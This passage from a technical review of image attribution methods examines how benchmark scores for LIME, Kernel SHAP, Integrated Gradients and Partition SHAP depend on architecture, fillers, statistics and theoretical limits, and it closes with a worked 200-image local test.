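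The two EfficientViTs share a design but differ in size, so comparing them gives a rough check of whether design affects the rankings. On the pointing game, the rank correlation between them is 0.67, well above the average of 0.35 for all pairs of models, which suggests that design matters for localisation. On the faithfulness estimate, it is 0.50, slightly less than the 0.58 between the smaller EfficientViT and ResNet-50. This gives no sign that design matters for faithfulness, though noise could hide an effect.

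A network's accuracy and confidence directly affect the scores. Suppose the target probability, as a fraction of its starting value, falls along the same curve on two networks, and the area under that curve is 0.2. If one network starts at 0.95 and the other at 0.60, the deletion scores are 0.19 and 0.12, although the maps are equally good. Comparing ranks within each network avoids most of this problem, but averaging raw scores over networks does not. Scoring only correctly classified images, as Kowsar and colleagues did, also gives each network a somewhat different set of images.

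Training can change a network's behaviour without changing its architecture. The PyTorch image library offers two sets of ImageNet weights for ResNet-50, with accuracies of about 76% and 81%. Jain and colleagues found that retraining ResNet-50 on images with missing patches made it more tolerant of masking. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the differences between ViT-Base and CLIP to the training objective, reasoning that both have the same backbone. Their main text describes both models as using 32-by-32-pixel patches, but the ViT-Base weights they list use 16-by-16 patches, so patch size may explain part of the difference.

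Preprocessing usually involves subtracting a mean from the pixel values and dividing by a standard deviation. Nishankar and colleagues used the standard ImageNet values for all eight networks, including a standard deviation of about 0.23. The usual ViT-B/16 weights in timm, the library that supplied their networks, are meant to be used with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that network probably received images with about twice the intended contrast.

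Training several copies of each architecture with the same data, recipe and preprocessing would separate these effects better. If the method rankings for two copies of ResNet-50 differed at least as much as those for a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, the difference would not be due to architecture. None of the five benchmarks includes this control. Blücher and colleagues come closest, with two differently trained versions of ResNet-50, but their 40 set-ups also vary the filler and the number of superpixels.

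## From a benchmark table to a choice of method

In the ImageNet results of Prabhakaran and colleagues, Partition SHAP has an average insertion score of 0.847 and Kernel SHAP has 0.736. A reader with a classifier to explain might conclude that Partition SHAP is the better choice. That conclusion rests on four premises:

- The insertion score measures what the reader needs to know.
- The two methods ran with comparable settings and budgets.
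- The gap of 0.111 is larger than chance would produce.
- The ranking also holds for the reader's own classifier and images.

If any of them is false, the recommendation does not follow, even if every number in the table is correct.

### What evidence each premise needs

The insertion score suits a user who wants to know which parts of a photograph are enough for the label, while the deletion score is closer to what a user needs to find the parts that are necessary for it. The two scores can rank a method very differently. In the same ImageNet table, Integrated Gradients ranks second of 11 methods on deletion and last on insertion.

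Testing a score on a case with a known answer gives stronger evidence that it fits its purpose. A team could train a copy of its classifier on photographs in which a small marker always accompanies one class, confirm that removing the marker changes the prediction, and check whether the maps with the best scores highlight the marker. The result applies only to the copy, but the team would learn if the score rewards the wrong maps.

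Scores based on removing pixels are a poor guide for a doctor who wants to know which parts of a scan are related to a disease. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all assign importance to suppressors (inputs that only help cancel noise), and so do these scores. A map that misleads the doctor by highlighting suppressors would therefore score well.

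Comparing methods under similar settings depends partly on how well those settings are reported. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between methods to five choices: the value function, the baseline, the path, the distribution of perturbed images, and the rule for passing credit back through a network's layers. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. A comparison cannot equalise all five, since the path is part of what distinguishes Integrated Gradients from Kernel SHAP. But it can use the same target score, filler, regions and computational budget for every method, and show that doubling the budget leaves the scores unchanged.

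The choice of filler alone can affect a score almost as much as the choice of method. Prabhakaran and colleagues tried six fillers with MorphoSHAP, and its insertion score varied by 0.096 across them. Adjustments made after seeing the scores can also bias a comparison. Rashid and colleagues used absolute values for two gradient-based methods because these scored better than signed values, and they report no similar tuning for LIME or Partition SHAP.

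Whether a gap between two methods exceeds chance depends on how much their difference varies from image to image. The published standard deviations give a rough estimate of this variation. If the two insertion scores were independent, their difference would have a standard deviation of 0.214. With 50 images, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would then be about 0.111 ± 0.06, which excludes zero. The deletion scores differ by only about 0.004 when the three networks are weighted equally, and it would take roughly 20,000 images to establish a difference that small. These intervals account only for variation from the choice of images. LIME and Kernel SHAP also vary between runs, so a careful comparison repeats them with new random samples.

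Rankings carry over only partly between architectures, so the last premise needs to be tested on the classifier the user wants to explain, with the same weights, preprocessing and kind of images. A published benchmark can suggest which methods to include in that test.

### Why no method is best for every question

Even a perfectly run benchmark could not identify one method that is best for all purposes. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the classifier f near an image x by a linear model g:

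g* = the g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) over random perturbations ξ

Here ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g on the perturbed image. The methods differ in ℓ and in the neighbourhood, which is the distribution of the perturbations.

| Method | Neighbourhood | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Masked images, weighted by the exponential kernel | Squared difference in scores |
| Kernel SHAP | Masked images, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Squared difference in scores |
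| Integrated Gradients | Copies of the image faded towards the baseline, all degrees equally likely | Squared difference in gradients |
| Plain gradient | Copies with a vanishingly small amount of noise | Squared difference in gradients |

Han and colleagues then proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any allowed g can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d. The proof finds an input where g's error is at least d and builds a neighbourhood that contains it. If the classifier is linear, d is zero and the bound is trivial.

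For example, the toy classifier returns 1 only when both eyes and the mouth are visible. Kernel SHAP's linear model gives each of these three regions a weight of 1/3. It matches the classifier on the original image and the baseline, but it predicts 2/3 when one eye is hidden, where the true score is 0. A linear model with a weight of 1 for each region and an intercept of −2 matches the classifier on the original image and on every image with one hidden region, but it predicts −2 for the baseline, where the true score is 0. Every linear model has an error of at least 1/3 on some coalition.

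This theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists, but that neighbourhood may consist of images of no practical interest. It also doesn't imply that all methods are equally good on average. If a user can specify which changes to the image matter, the best linear explanation for those changes is the one fitted to them.

The result matters for benchmarks because every removal test also uses a particular neighbourhood. Han and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients did better than the plain gradient and SmoothGrad when they set those features to zero, but worse when they added random noise instead. They used only tabular data, but the filler effects on image benchmarks are consistent with the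 same explanation.

Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that exactly recovers the classifier when the classifier is linear. For continuous inputs, this favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which return the weights, over LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which return each weight multiplied by its input. The advice is debatable for images, because weight times input, rather than the weight alone, measures how much a region contributed compared with a black baseline.

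Shrinking the neighbourhood until the classifier looks linear can also leave an explanation that applies to very little of the data. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) constructs data in which two classes lie on concentric spheres. Any linear explanation for this data either has a large error or holds only in a region whose share of the data shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

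### Questions that a complete attribution may not answer

Han and colleagues prove that an explanation fails somewhere. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that it can fail at the very image it explains. They consider a user who looks at one attribution and tries to infer how the classifier responds to small changes in that feature, for example whether brightening a pixel would raise the score. Specificity and sensitivity are the user's guaranteed rates of correct answers when the first or the second of two candidate behaviours is true. For any method that satisfies completeness and linearity,

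specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip already achieves equality, so the attribution gives no guaranteed improvement over guessing.

A classifier that depends on a single pixel shows why. Suppose the pixel's value is 0.8, the baseline is 0, and the classifier scores 0.5 at 0.8 and 0 at the baseline. The pixel's attribution must then be 0.5 by completeness, but the score could be rising, falling or flat near 0.8, because many different curves pass through both points. The same argument applies to images with many pixels when the classifier is a sum of one-pixel functions, since by linearity each pixel's attribution depends only on its own term.

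The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of small changes that the user asks about, and that the set of possible classifiers is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks usually meet the second condition. Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and exact Owen values satisfy completeness and linearity. LIME does not satisfy completeness, so the theorem does not cover it. The result is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary of it, which is that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

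The guarantee covers the worst case over all classifiers, but training might produce only well-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a proof and an experiment. They prove that for the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign in 25% to 50% of cases for a range of baselines. They also trained ten networks on each of three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10) and varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing at predicting whether a change would raise the score and whether the score was sensitive to the pixel at all.

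Gradients and LIME did no better on the images, although they sometimes did on tabular data. The LIME result is weak evidence, because this version had only 100 noisy copies from which to fit a model of at least 784 pixels. The experiment also tested single pixels, whereas users mostly interpret regions.

A stronger objection is that the theorem does not show that the methods fail at questions about masking. Replacing a region with filler changes it all the way to the baseline, and the first assumption excludes such a change. The theorem does show that a positive attribution does not guarantee that brightening a region would raise the score, and that a zero attribution does not guarantee that the classifier ignores the region.

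Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing such questions directly. Suppose the score cannot change faster than the input, and the user wants to detect a change of more than 1% in the score when pixels change by up to 5%. By their formula, five evaluations detect the effect of a single pixel with over 90% probability. Ten pixels together, such as a small watermark, require about 20,000 evaluations, because the requirement grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A user who only wants to know whether erasing the watermark changes the label needs just a few evaluations per image, each with a different plausible replacement.

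Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, generalise the problem. They take all the functions that could be the classifier and agree with its prediction, then keep only those that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one, where complexity is measured by how well a set's functions can fit random labels. By this standard, plain gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, and SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees of unrestricted depth. Both become informative if the function is known to be simple enough, for instance a smooth function with small gradients in the first case or a shallow tree in the second.

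Günther and colleagues work with tabular data and leave image classification to future research. Their positive results suggest supporting a map with evidence of stability, by showing that it also holds for all inputs close to the image. Averaging over a dataset can also add information. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) studies when a small average absolute SHAP value over the data justifies ignoring a feature.

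### How people judged the maps

Two of the benchmark papers also report which maps people found helpful. Rashid and colleagues recruited 20 graduate students who knew machine learning but not explanation methods. Each student ranked four unlabelled maps for the same four photographs: a butterfly, a ladybug, a street sign and a bench.

| Method | Ranked first | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT (colour tree) | 51% | 1.79 |
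| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Partition SHAP | 6% | 3.24 |

The preference for ShapBPT over Partition SHAP is clear (p = 0.00008). ShapBPT's lead over Grad-CAM and LIME is not significant at the usual 5% level, with p-values of 0.079 and 0.092. The comparison used only four photographs, so the ranking might also change with other images.

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested 43 people on photographs from 150 ImageNet classes. Participants first saw one map with the part of the photograph it ranked highest, and picked the object's class from four options or answered "not sure". They then saw the whole photograph with all four maps and chose the one or two clearest.

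| Method | Correct guesses | Share of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| Partition SHAP | 81.6% | Not stated |

The three published preference shares add up to 99.9%, so either almost nobody chose Partition SHAP or the shares exclude it. The study reports 976 trials, but 43 people with 20 images each would give 860. Participants were fastest with MorphoSHAP, at a median of 6.8 seconds, but the differences were not significant. Every method showed an area the same size as MorphoSHAP's top-ranked shape, which may favor MorphoSHAP. Neither study included Kernel SHAP or Integrated Gradients.

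These results do not measure faithfulness, because the participants did not know what the classifier relied on. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow, a faithful map highlights the snow. Participants shown only the snow could not guess "wolf", and would probably prefer a map that neatly outlines the animal. The students in the first study said they preferred ShapBPT because its maps looked crisp and clean, but a map can look that way without being faithful. In the second study, people guessed better with Grad-CAM than with Partition SHAP, although Partition SHAP has the higher insertion score on ImageNet.

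Prabhakaran and colleagues call the guessing task forward simulation, a term that usually means predicting a model's output, but their participants named the object. A study could test faithfulness more directly by showing people a map, asking them to predict the classifier's output after the snow is removed, and comparing their predictions with the actual output.

### Ruling methods out

A user can often narrow the choice without a benchmark. To learn how one known feature, such as a watermark, affects the classifier's output, the user can edit that feature and run the classifier again, without an attribution map. Otherwise, the user can rule out methods on practical grounds by answering the following questions.

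| Question | Answer | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Can the user compute gradients? | No | Integrated Gradients |
| Does the map need to show evidence against the class? | Yes | None of the four, but all versions with absolute values, as well as h-Shap, Ra-NEM and DeepFaith |
| Do the attributions need to add up to the change in score? | Yes | LIME |
| What is the smallest unit of interest? | Single pixels | LIME, Kernel SHAP and, at ordinary budgets, Partition SHAP |
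| What is the smallest unit of interest? | Regions with natural outlines | Partition SHAP on rectangles |
| What is the budget? | Fewer evaluations than regions | LIME and Kernel SHAP |
| What is the budget? | Under 100 forward-pass equivalents | Integrated Gradients with 50 or more steps |
| Does the classifier cope with half-faded images? | No | Integrated Gradients with that baseline |
| Does the classifier cope with randomly masked images? | No | LIME, Kernel SHAP and Partition SHAP with that filler |

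Answering the last two questions takes a quick check on a few dozen images. If hiding a random quarter of the regions with a given filler usually changes the predicted label, a masking method that uses that filler mainly measures the damage the filler does. The user should also check that the baseline alone scores low for the class, and compare its colours with those of the likely evidence. A black baseline is unsuitable for a killer whale with any method, because much of the animal is black. If no baseline passes these checks, none of the four methods is a good choice, and the user would do better to replace parts of the image with real content and record how the prediction changes.

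Suppose a hospital can send scans to a vendor's classifier but has no access to its gradients, and it needs regional attributions that sum to the difference between the classifier's output for the scan and its output for a baseline image. The lack of gradients rules out Integrated Gradients, and the sum requirement rules out LIME. If the tumours have irregular outlines, Kernel SHAP on superpixels is the natural candidate, provided the hospital can run the classifier several times per superpixel.

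### A local test on 200 images

When several methods remain, users can compare them on their own classifier. Suppose a team with gradient access wants to compare all four. It draws 200 images at random from those the classifier will process in use and divides each into 50 superpixels. Every method explains the probability of the predicted class.

The team limits each map to 1,000 forward-pass equivalents. That allows 1,000 evaluations with LIME, Kernel SHAP or Partition SHAP, or 500 steps of Integrated Gradients if the software skips the weight gradients. The team computes every map twice, once with a grey filler and once with a heavy blur, and also uses each filler image as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. It then adds up the pixel attributions of Partition SHAP and Integrated Gradients within each superpixel, so that all methods rank the same 50 regions.

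A deletion curve over 50 superpixels has 51 points. Its endpoints are the original image and the filler image. All curves for the same image and filler share these endpoints, so each curve needs 49 new evaluations, and deletion and insertion together need 98. The team scores all eight maps of an image with both fillers. It also scores five random rankings as a control.

| Item | Equivalents per image | For 200 images |
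|---|---|---|
| Maps: 4 methods × 2 fillers × 1,000 | 8,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Scoring the maps: 8 maps × 2 fillers × 98 | 1,568 | 313,600 |
| Scoring random rankings: 5 × 2 fillers × 98 | 980 | 196,000 |
| Original image and two filler images | 3 | 600 |
| Total | 10,551 | 2,110,200 |

Scoring accounts for 24% of the total. At 1,000 images per second, the whole test takes about 35 minutes, not counting segmentation and other work outside the classifier.

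For the main result, the team uses only the scores in which the map and the test have different fillers. It subtracts deletion from insertion and averages the two combinations to get one number per method and image. The scores with matching fillers show how much advantage a shared filler gives. The random rankings should average close to zero. If they don't, the scoring code probably has an error. If a method's interval overlaps that of the random rankings, the results don't show that the method ranks regions better than chance.

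To compare two methods, the team takes the difference between their scores on each image. If these differences have mean m and standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval is m ± 1.97 · s/√200. The spreads that Prabhakaran and colleagues published for Kernel SHAP and Partition SHAP suggest an s of at most about 0.35, which gives ±0.05. Four methods form six pairs, and correcting for six comparisons widens the interval to about ±0.065. In their ResNet-50 results, Kernel SHAP was 0.267 ahead of Integrated Gradients and 0.046 behind Partition SHAP. A test on 200 images would clearly detect the larger gap but could miss the smaller one.

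LIME and Kernel SHAP still have an advantage because their maps are fitted to the same superpixels that the test removes. Scoring every method again on a second, independent segmentation adds 509,600 evaluations, or 24%, and shows whether the ranking of the methods depends on the choice of superpixels.

Before running the test, the team should decide how large a difference in score would matter, for example 0.05. It can then choose the fastest method whose interval rules out scoring more than that amount below the top scorer. If the intervals are too wide to decide, testing four times as many images will halve their width.
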